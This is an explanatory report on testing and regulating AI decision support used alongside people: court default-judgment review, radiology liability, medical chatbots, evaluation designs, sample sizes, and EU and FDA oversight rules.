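When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the court can rule for the creditor by default, which leaves court staff as the main protection against a bad claim. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. The court's attorneys have an average of four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and concluded that it should have denied 4% outright and awarded less in 10%.

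Judges and court attorneys helped build an assistant that uses a language model to check each requirement. It marks the requirement as satisfied or not and quotes the passages in the case files that support its answer. The user can click through to the original page.

Worledge and colleagues tested the assistant with 66 law students, who each reviewed 12 cases after 80 minutes of training. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the seven requirements than students without it, and took about a quarter less time. They made 62% fewer errors on the requirement to document how much the debtor owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but accepted some. The assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements. Students who used it were slightly more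 accurate than the assistant alone on six of them, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The result fits the argument that people check advice when checking takes little effort. Case files average about 55 pages, so finding the date of a borrower's last payment takes time, but confirming a quoted date takes seconds. Tracing who had owned the debt takes more reasoning, and the time saved on that requirement was smaller and not statistically significant.

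Worledge and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. The students had up to ten minutes per case, and their screen listed every requirement, which the court's standard procedure does not. Even without the assistant, the students were stricter than the court. In one of the researchers' samples, the court had rejected none of the 92 requests, although six had defects that should have led to rejection. The assistant might therefore help court staff more than it helped the students. But staff with only four minutes might also accept a recommendation without opening the quoted page.

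Serious defects were too rare to support a firm conclusion about the cases that matter most. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have prevented judgment, and students caught nine with the assistant and eight without it. The difference was larger when the creditor had asked for too much money. Students caught 17 of 18 such errors with the assistant and 11 without it.

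### How liability changes reliance

Doctors have more at stake than crowdworkers when they override a correct prediction, because they may have to defend the decision in court. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes experiments by Bernstein and colleagues in which mock jurors considered malpractice claims against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed in one case and a lung cancer in another. When an AI system had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

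Agarwal and colleagues' model of a radiologist's decision helps to show what this could do to reliance. If *p* is the probability that the patient has the disease, the radiologist should treat the scan as positive when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed case.

Suppose a missed bleed is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up scan. A doctor should then order the scan when the risk of a bleed is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. Now suppose the AI recommends a scan, and the added legal risk of overruling it makes a miss twice as bad for her. Her threshold falls to 1 in 41, or 2.4%. She will order scans for patients whose risk is between 2.4% and 4.8%, although by the original 20-to-1 weighting they would be better off without one.

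Bernstein calls this defensive medicine and warns that it raises costs and makes patients anxious. More training about the model's weaknesses would not prevent it, because the radiologist may have judged the model accurately.

Mock jurors were less likely to rule against the radiologist when they were given information about the AI's error rate. Bernstein and colleagues also found that jurors could be more inclined to think a doctor had met the duty of care if the doctor double-checked the AI's results, though busy doctors may not have time to do this. These jurors were deciding invented cases, and real courts have set few precedents so far. But fear of a lawsuit can influence doctors whether or not real juries would decide the same way.

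The American Medical Association wants new laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants developers to carry insurance and disclose their products' limitations. The terms of the liability protection would affect how much doctors rely on AI. If the laws protected doctors who followed a wrong recommendation but not those who overrode a correct one, agreeing with the model would become even safer for doctors legally.

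### Whether to remove the doctor

In August 2026 the AMA's journal, *JAMA*, published an essay arguing that doctors may soon make AI's results worse. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler and the technology executives Neal and Vinod Khosla. They predict that AI working alone will be ready for some, perhaps many, medical tasks by 2030. The essay is an opinion piece, as Owens (2026) notes in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, although some coverage treated it as a research finding. It draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment.

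Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the evidence in the essay. In 159 simulated consultations, physician evaluators rated a Google system better than other physicians at gathering information from patients. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 doctors who reviewed 302 of them. A Microsoft system found the correct diagnosis in difficult cases about four times as often as doctors did.

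The doctors in the Microsoft test could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, a restriction no hospital would impose. More importantly, these comparisons set AI against doctors working without it, so they don't test what happens when a doctor supervises a model. The essay relies on two reviews for its claim that supervision by doctors makes results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that where AI alone outperformed humans alone, teams of the two did worse than the AI. The other review, of 52 clinical studies, concludes that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone, which is weaker than showing that the doctors made results worse.

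Emanuel and his co-authors give two reasons to expect doctors to become a burden. One is algorithm aversion, which they say is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is that doctors may lose skills they no longer practise, as researchers have observed among specialists who used AI during colonoscopies. Doctors who are supposed to catch the model's mistakes would then gradually become less able to do so.

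The authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that a few recent studies found doctors equal or superior to AI. Two of the authors also have a financial stake in the answer. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a medical AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

The AMA, whose members' work is at stake, objects to both the evidence and the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says that some of the cited studies were simulations rather than blinded trials and that some contradict the essay's thesis, according to 凤凰网's Chinese report on the dispute, *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). He gives the example of research in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. Emanuel replied that the essay predicts what AI will be able to do four years from now. That is a fair answer to complaints about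 older models, but better models would still need trials with real patients.

Whyte also told Owens that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, makes a related point but concedes that, on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can beat doctors who have the same AI. It compares these tasks to licensing exams, which test reasoning apart from the rest of a doctor's work. This objection is strongest where someone has to examine the patient or notice that the record is incomplete. It is weaker for tasks such as reading a standard scan, where the model may receive nearly all the relevant information.

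Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest a more limited change than removing doctors altogether. They used the model's prediction for each chest X-ray to calculate whether the case should go to the model alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the prediction. The calculation accounted for the accuracy of each option and the cost of a radiologist's time. It assigned most cases to either the model or an unassisted radiologist. Radiologists remained useful because the clinical history gave them information the model lacked, but they often lost that advantage when they saw the prediction. If they could learn to combine the history and the prediction correctly, the same calculation would assign many more cases to a radiologist with the model's help.

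## Study designs for testing people and model together

A chatbot receives only what its user types, so the quality of its advice depends partly on the user, whereas a chest X-ray model receives the same image whichever radiologist uses it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how well people do when they ask language models for medical advice.

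Researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios, with symptoms of anything from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

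Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and ran 300 more conversations in which GPT-4o played the patient.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People who used a model chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

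Some of the loss happened before the models gave any advice. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out relevant information, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. This helps explain why the models named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when they had the whole scenario. Users then often left the right condition out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Users named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

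The scoring may somewhat exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and the models may have listed more conditions than people did. The gap was smaller for the choice of action, which doesn't have this problem.

Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The simulated patients did better than real people and varied far less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either in all ten attempts or in none. Their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to which scenarios real people found hard.

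The data are from 2024, and newer models may be better at drawing out a patient's symptoms. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores would help real users, and they recommend testing models with these users before any public release in healthcare.

### Six designs

The table lists the main ways to test decision support, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Monitoring comes last because it can only begin after release.

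| Design | What goes in | What it measures | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Labelled past cases | The model's accuracy and calibration | What people do with the predictions |
| Simulated users | A language model playing the user | Obvious faults in a conversation or screen | How real people respond |
| Silent running | Live cases, with predictions that staff can't see | Accuracy on current cases, and disagreements between staff and model | How staff would respond to the predictions |
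| Experiment on past cases | Intended users, and cases with known answers | Team accuracy and reliance with each display | Behaviour under real pressure, and effects on patients or customers |
| Staged randomised introduction | Real users and live cases, with chance deciding who gets the model first | Effects on real decisions and outcomes | Which part of the system caused the effect, and most rare harms |
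| Monitoring after release | Records of predictions, decisions and outcomes | Changes in the model, the cases and users' habits | What people would have decided without the model |

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes a similar order for models that help doctors choose heart drugs. It leaves out simulated users and adds a test on data from other places and later periods.

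In a silent run, a hospital connects the model to its live systems and stores the predictions without showing them to staff. This can reveal problems that a held-out test misses, such as records that arrive late or kinds of patients the model can't handle. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British system that began with a silent run, and reports that this eliminated the risk of automation bias. The hospital could not have measured automation bias during that run, because staff did not see the predictions. *TRIAGE*, a paper on evaluating diagnostic AI, separates silent use, which can detect changes in calibration, from studies of how predictions change clinicians' decisions.

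During a silent run, staff judge the same cases as the model without its help, so if the right answers later become known, the hospital can count how often both are right, only one is, or neither is. As in the earlier example of 100 reviews, these counts give the best possible team score, but the hospital can't tell from them how often staff would accept the model's corrections.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for silent trials in health settings. Associate Professor McCradden, who leads a project to write such guidelines, would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Such a rule would close a gap, but meeting it would not show a hospital how its staff rely on the model.

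Organisations usually introduce a new system in phases. If they draw lots for the order, the wards or offices still waiting serve as a comparison group. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers who study how language models affect people's performance. One of them called phased introductions an underused opportunity, and a fairly cheap one because many companies would work in phases anyway.

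The comparison weakens if staff who have the model share what they learn from it, or if those still waiting use a chatbot of their own. Some of the researchers suggested keeping the groups apart. Others suggested an amnesty at the end of the study, when participants could admit to having used AI so that the researchers could exclude their data. Randomising single cases has a similar weakness, because a judge who sees a risk score in half of her cases may start to apply its logic to the other half.

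*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI after deployment, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice. Even good records of routine use have no comparison group unless the organisation continues to hide the model's prediction in a small random share of cases.

### When a simpler test is good enough

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations into three levels, which also suit tests of confidence scores and other parts of a display. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, or a shortened version of it. In human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people do a simplified task. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features an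 explanation contains.

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend tests without people mainly for types of model that experiments with people have already validated. By that standard, a developer should rely on simulated users only after comparing them with real ones on a similar task. Bean and colleagues made that comparison, and their simulated patients failed it. The researchers tried only one set of instructions for simulating a patient, so a simulation built from records of real conversations might do better.

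Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask what a simplified task has to keep from the real one. For decision support, the evidence from professionals suggests keeping any information that the user has and the model lacks. The hotel and speed-dating experiments were human-grounded, and they work well for general questions, such as whether people distinguish 60% accuracy from 90%. But an online participant who has only the model's inputs can't stand in for a doctor who has just spoken to the patient.

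### Benchmarks for people and models together

A developer who wants to compare several models needs a test that others can repeat. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the project's web page, writes the result as

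*Y* = *fᵢ*(*K*, *L*)

where *Y* is the team's performance with model *i*, *K* is the computing budget and *L* is the minutes of human time. Setting *K* to zero gives the person's score alone, and setting *L* to zero gives the model's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 80 alone, 83 when a moderator spends one minute on each review, and 84 when she spends five. The first minute adds three points and the next four add only one, so her employer might reasonably ask her to spend just one minute on each review.

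*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues for benchmarks that test people and AI together. Its reasoning is that developers improve whatever benchmarks reward, so tests of AI working alone steer research towards replacing people. The first study it suggests would compare four ways of fixing real software faults: a programmer alone, an AI alone, the two working together in real time, and the two passing work back and forth. The study would count the faults fixed and measure how well the programmers solve other problems without help before and after the session.

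*CentaurEval* (2025) is a benchmark for testing programmers and AI together. Its tasks include parts that the best coding agents can't do alone, and enough laborious work that a person would be slow without AI. This makes it useful for comparing how well different tools support a programmer. It can't be used to estimate how often ordinary programming needs a person, because its designers chose tasks that AI is unlikely to solve alone.

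A joint score also depends on who takes part. Kulveit and colleagues single out people's skill at working with AI as a particularly important source of confusion, and want researchers to find a way to measure it. A hospital could use a joint benchmark to shortlist models, but it would still have to test its choice with its own doctors.

### A minimum study

Suppose a review site wants to choose between two screens for its moderators, one that shows the model's prediction and one that adds a confidence score. The smallest useful study would divide moderators at random into three groups, one for each screen and one with no model. The site would also score the model alone on the same reviews. It would need the group with no model to tell whether either screen helped, and the model's own score to tell whether the moderators were making the model's answers worse.

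The participants should be the site's own moderators, with the training they would get at work. This can be expensive. Paskov and colleagues interviewed one researcher who studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. If moderators differ widely in their experience of AI, the site can group them by experience and randomise within each group. The prediction should appear at the same point as it will at work, since asking moderators for their own answer before they see it may change how they use it.

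The model should also make mistakes as often in the study as it does in ordinary use, and the easiest way to ensure this is to choose recent reviews at random. But if the model is very accurate, the study will contain few mistakes. Moderators who each judge 30 reviews would see about six wrong predictions if the model is 80% accurate, but most would see one or none if it is 98% accurate. In the second case, the site would learn little about how well moderators catch the model's mistakes. It could run a separate experiment with extra mistakes, but people adjust to the error rate they observe, so the team's accuracy in that experiment would be a poor forecast of its accuracy in ordinary use.

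The site should choose its main measure before collecting data. For most purposes this would be team accuracy, with more harmful errors weighted more heavily. Measures of reliance would help explain the result. If the site tested ten independent measures at the 5% level and none had really changed, the chance of at least one false finding would be 40%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about this freedom to choose among measures, and also recommends fixing the model version for the length of the study.

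### How many people to recruit

Suppose the site expects 80% team accuracy with one screen and 83% with the other. A common rule of thumb for the number of decisions needed in each group is

*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the average of the two accuracies and *d* is the difference between them. The 16 is a rounded value that gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) at 5% significance. Here,

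16 × 0.815 × 0.185 / 0.03² ≈ 2,680 decisions per group.

This assumes every decision is independent, but decisions by the same person tend to be alike, because some moderators are better than others. If each moderator judges *m* reviews and the correlation between one person's results is *r*, the site has to multiply the number of decisions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 30 reviews each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.45. The site then needs about 6,570 decisions in each group, from 219 moderators.

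| Reviews per moderator | Moderators per group |
|---|---|
| 10 | 389 |
| 30 | 219 |
| 60 | 177 |

Having each moderator judge more reviews helps less and less. However many reviews each one judged, the site would still need at least 134 moderators per group. It should also give different moderators different reviews, since a result based on the same 30 reviews might not hold for other reviews.

All three groups together would need 657 moderators. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total, and a study of that size could easily miss a three-point difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would set a stricter significance level for new findings, 0.5% instead of 5%, which requires about 70% more people.

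Few employers have 657 moderators, and fewer have 657 radiologists. One solution is to look only for larger differences, since telling 80% from 86% takes about 52 people per group. Another is to have everyone use both screens, so that differences in ability largely cancel out. If each person judged 15 reviews with each screen, about 170 people in total could be enough to detect a three-point difference. That figure assumes that the change of screen affects everyone equally and that using one screen doesn't alter how people use the other. The second assumption may well be wrong, because a moderator who has learned from the confidence scores when to doubt the model may remember this when the scores are no longer shown.

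*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects statistical power as a goal for studies of how much AI increases people's abilities. After trying out its procedure with volunteers, it argues that researchers should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. A company deciding whether to release a product does need one, but description is still valuable alongside the numbers. In Bean and colleagues' study, the averages revealed a failure and 30 conversations helped explain it.

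### Keeping up with new models

People who run such studies object that models change faster than studies finish. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model refused far more requests after an update, when the earlier version was no longer available. Another pointed out that when reviewers ask about a newer model, researchers have to recruit new people and can't just rerun the study as they would a benchmark.

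Some interviewees say providers should guarantee access to a fixed version of the model. This works for a hospital that buys a model and controls when it changes. It helps much less when a company's product depends on a chatbot that another firm updates, because the study's results may not apply to the next version. An update can also make people and the model perform worse together even when the model itself improves, so a major update is a good reason to repeat the study.

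Kulveit and colleagues reply that not every version needs a study with people. Developers can test each version without participants and save studies with real users for systems close to deployment. This is sound if the earlier tests only decide which versions go forward. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest simulated users for quick screening, but concede that these probably underrepresent fatigue, biases and the variety of real users. Given Bean and colleagues' results, even screening with simulated users needs checking.

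Studies with people can also be faster than their publication dates suggest. Bean and colleagues collected all their data in under eight weeks, from 21 August to 14 October 2024, but the paper appeared almost 16 months later. Writing the scenarios and running three pilot studies took extra time, but a developer could reuse most of that work for the next version.

### Whether participants behave like real users

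The researcher who told Paskov and colleagues about the model's extra refusals also worried that the tasks in a cybersecurity study were too artificial: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Bean and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, that their participants were not ill or frightened. People with real symptoms might describe them more fully, or might panic and leave out more.

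Bean and colleagues reply that testing should begin with written scenarios and move to more realistic conditions once a system succeeds. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, a paper on clinical decision tools, argues that success in practice is predicted by whether an evaluation asks people to respond to the tool at all. On that view, an imperfect study with users is more informative than a better test of the model alone. This is convincing for finding serious faults and comparing displays, but less so for predicting the size of a benefit, because stakes, workload and colleagues may all change how far people follow the model. A staged randomised introduction of the tool can measure the benefit directly.

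### The cost of waiting

A study also delays the deployment of a system that may be useful. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists missed opportunities as a consequence of underestimating AI, and a trial can have the same consequence for its control group. In the Swedish screening trial, screening found about 70 fewer cancers among women who had standard readings than among those whose mammograms the model also assessed, though no one could be sure of this difference before the trial.

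Whether the delay is worthwhile depends partly on how soon anyone would notice a harmful system. Let *q* be the probability that the system helps, *g* its monthly benefit if it does, and *h* its monthly harm if it doesn't. If the study takes *T* months, and without it the harm would continue for *M* months before someone withdrew the system, testing first is better when

(1 − *q*) × *h* × *M* > *q* × *g* × *T*.

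Suppose the possible benefit and harm are equal and the study takes three months. If a harmful system would stay in use for two years, testing is worthwhile unless the developer is at least 89% sure that the system helps. If users would expose the harm within three months, testing is worthwhile only when harm is more likely than benefit. The calculation leaves out the cost of the study and the chance that the study gives the wrong answer.

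The objection is therefore strong where mistakes soon become obvious and are easy to reverse, but weak for bail, lending or child welfare, where the outcome of a rejected option may never become known. Even when a delay would be harmful, an organisation that can't give everyone the system at once can still randomise the order in which people get it, without increasing the average wait.

### Users who change after release

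People may also use a model differently after months of practice. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might gain little from AI now and a good deal after six months of learning about it. Another complained that studies confuse how well people use AI today with how well they will use it in a few years. But trust in AI teammates tends to decline after people initially overestimate them, according to a review cited by Kulveit and colleagues. Doctors who rely on a model may also lose some of their own skills.

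Users' decisions change as they learn to work with a model, which limits how long a study's results remain useful. The study is still worth doing, because the decisions people make while they are learning affect real patients and customers. Researchers can measure some of the learning by giving users feedback as often as they would get it at work and comparing their early decisions with their later ones, but slower changes will appear only after release.

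The review site could track them by hiding the prediction in a random 5% of reviews. If the gap between the moderators' scores with and without the model grew, they might be getting better at using the model, or they might be getting worse at judging reviews alone, which would make the model look more helpful than it is. As long as the reviews had not become harder, the site could find out which by comparing the moderators' scores on reviews without predictions to the scores of the group that had no model in the original study.

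## What laws and reporting standards require

The review site would run its study by choice. Where a wrong decision can deprive someone of a job or a correct diagnosis, regulators often require the developer to provide something before release, whether a figure for the model's accuracy, an assurance that a person oversees it, or evidence of how well people decide with its help. The European Union relies mostly on accuracy figures and human oversight. The United States requires evidence about users for some medical software and leaves other medical software unreviewed.

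### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main rules on accuracy and oversight apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I covers products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. None of these rules applies yet. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists their start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

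Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could change the expected accuracy and, when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. A buyer would therefore learn more than a single accuracy figure. But the declared accuracy describes the system alone, and neither article stops a provider from measuring it entirely on held-out data. The articles also don't mention calibration or the accuracy of the final decisions people make with the system.

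Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, interpreting their output, overriding them and stopping them. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when people use the system's recommendations to make decisions.

Knowing that an aid can fail only weakly protects users from following its wrong advice. Skitka's participants knew that their aid could fail, but they still often followed it when accurate gauges contradicted it. A provider might comply by giving users a warning and a training session, and those users might still accept as much wrong advice as before.

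For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, Article 14 also bars the organisation using the system from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second checker helps most when the two people make different mistakes, but they may make the same ones if both start from the system's suggested match.

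None of these articles explicitly requires testing with users. The best argument that the Act still requires it is based on Article 9, under which providers must test high-risk systems before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance. This testing must ensure that the system meets all the requirements in that part of the Act, including effective oversight under Article 14. A provider probably cannot measure whether people can oversee a system without observing some of them as they try to.

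Other provisions support a weaker reading. Article 9 permits testing in real-world conditions but does not require it. Annex IV, which lists the technical documents a provider must prepare, calls for an "assessment" of the oversight measures needed, and a written analysis might satisfy that requirement.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise automation bias. Until there is an agreed standard, providers will have considerable freedom to choose their own. A standard could be based on measures of reliance. For example, a provider could commit in advance to showing that overseers reject at least half of the system's wrong recommendations and no more than 5% of its right ones.

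### Which medical software escapes American review

In the United States, decision support for doctors needs no review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, under an exemption Congress created in 2016. The FDA's current guidance, dated 29 January 2026 and transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), explains the exemption's four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines. Its recommendations must go to a health professional, because software that advises patients counts as a device. The developer must intend the software to let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

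This last condition concerns reliance, but it depends on what the developer intends rather than on what doctors do. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by describing in plain language the algorithm, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, and by noting anything missing or unexpected in the patient's record. Developers may need to test usability "in some cases".

The exemption therefore assumes that a doctor who can check a recommendation will check it. Experiments on explanations give that assumption little support. Few of Bansal and colleagues' online participants reported using the explanations to check the model's reasoning. Doctors may be more careful, but a developer can claim the exemption without finding out whether they are.

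The FDA considers automation bias when it decides which software to regulate. It doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions because it reasons that a doctor in a hurry has no time to consider other information. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary on a version of the FDA's guidance issued three weeks earlier, objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the agency cited only one article, from 2004, to support its concern. Newer evidence is mixed. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure made pathologists' errors from automation bias larger but not more frequent.

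The 2026 guidance is looser than the previous version. According to Cooley, the FDA used to insist that software offer more than one recommendation. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce its device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance gives examples and explains what would bring each one back under review.

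| Software the FDA does not intend to regulate | Change that would bring it under review |
|---|---|
| Estimates the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Suggests a course of care for chronic low back pain | Handles acute back pain after an injury |
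| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also analyses the image |

These distinctions are based on urgency and the type of data, which are reasonable signs of risk, but not on how people respond to the advice. The software would stay in the left-hand column even if a doctor followed its antibiotic recommendation every time without reading the reasons.

Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) calls the FDA's January changes a significant shift in the agency's approach. In the same week, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

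### Which devices need evidence about users

An FDA rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, covers software that helps doctors judge whether a lesion on a scan is cancerous. The developer must show that the software improves the performance of readers, the doctors who interpret the images. Innolitics' *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD* lists both a test of the model alone and a study with several readers and many cases. Regulators often expect such studies to be fully crossed, as RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* explains. Every reader then judges every case both with and without the software, so the result doesn't depend on which readers got the easy cases.

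Developers of software that only detects suspicious areas must also show that it improves reader performance, but they have more choice about how. The rule quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* lists tests of the software alone, side-by-side comparisons and reader studies, "as applicable". Some developers may therefore be able to support a claim that their software improves reader performance without running a reader study.

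Even a full reader study only compares doctors with the software to doctors without it, so software can pass even if it would do better alone. This is a sensible test if a doctor has to make the decision anyway, but the average can hide new mistakes. Suppose readers miss 20 of 100 cancers without the software and 15 with it. They may have found nine more with its help and missed four they would have found without it. A hospital would want to know about those four, since better training or a different display might prevent those misses.

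Rules of this kind cover only particular uses of imaging software, which probably helps explain why developers had tested so few of the authorised radiology devices with a human in the loop.

### Human factors tests and software updates

Any medical device can harm patients if people use it wrongly, so the FDA also reviews what it calls human factors. Its final guidance on what developers should submit came out on 29 May 2026 and took effect on 1 August. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) describes how a developer decides whether to include a validation test, in which intended users try the finished device.

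A developer modifying an existing device can usually omit the test if the interface, users, uses, setting, training and labelling all stay the same. For other devices, the developer considers whether the product involves new or altered critical tasks, those where a mistake could cause serious harm. If it does, the developer weighs the interface's complexity, its record in use and the existing safeguards. A test may still be unnecessary if the interface is simple and familiar.

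FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation to industry, applies this procedure to two updates. In the first, a colour touchscreen replaces the monochrome screen that doctors use to program an implanted pump, and the FDA expects a full report with a new user test. The second changes how well an algorithm detects lesions in the gut but leaves the screen unchanged, and the FDA expects only a conclusion and a short summary.

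The second example is questionable for decision support. Users adapt to a model's pattern of errors as well as to its screen, so even a more accurate version can make the user and model perform worse together. For instance, an update that starts to miss flat lesions but catches more of the others would change what the doctor needs to watch for, without any visible change on the screen.

The categories determine what a developer sends to the agency, not how much it has to test, and staff confirmed at the same event that the categories don't lower the standard of validation. Lenz also expects reviewers to keep asking for user studies in practice, and thinks the guidance may lead more companies to run them. But a study can test whether a doctor can operate the software without testing whether she notices its wrong diagnoses. To test that, a developer would have to include wrong diagnoses on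 purpose.

### What researchers and developers should report

Reporting guidelines apply once someone has decided to run a study. They list what the paper should contain, and they are binding only where journals require them.

DECIDE-AI, which Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, covers the first small studies of decision support with real patients, and much of it concerns the clinicians. Researchers should report how they recruited and trained users, when the advice appeared, how users reached the final decision, and how usable they found the system. One item covers the level of agreement between users and the system, and cases where users departed from a recommendation or changed their minds because of one. A hospital would learn far more about reliance from a paper that reported all this than from the FDA's short summary, though the paper might still leave out whether users were right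 to change their minds.

CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials, including several about human use (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020). Researchers should state what expertise users needed to handle the input data, explain how the model's output contributed to decisions, and either report an analysis of the model's errors or justify not doing one. They can satisfy every item without counting how often clinicians followed wrong advice.

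Reviews differ on how well trials comply with CONSORT-AI. Plana and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, found that none of 41 trials met the whole standard, and 38 had no analysis of performance errors. Martindale and colleagues (2024) found that among 65 trials, the median trial reported 90% of the items. These results are compatible, because many of the trials in the earlier review predated the guideline, and a trial can report 90% of the items and still omit the error analysis. That omission matters more than most for studying reliance, because doctors' judgement is supposed to help when the model is wrong.

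Model cards, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019), are short documents that developers publish with a model. A card lists the intended users and uses, the uses to avoid, and the model's performance, broken down by group where relevant. It should also mention whether the model is meant to inform decisions central to people's lives. None of the standard headings is for results with users. A heading for the accuracy of users and model together would be easy to add, but research on existing cards suggests that many developers would leave it blank. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the sections on evaluation and limitations much less often than the one on training.

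### Green's proposal

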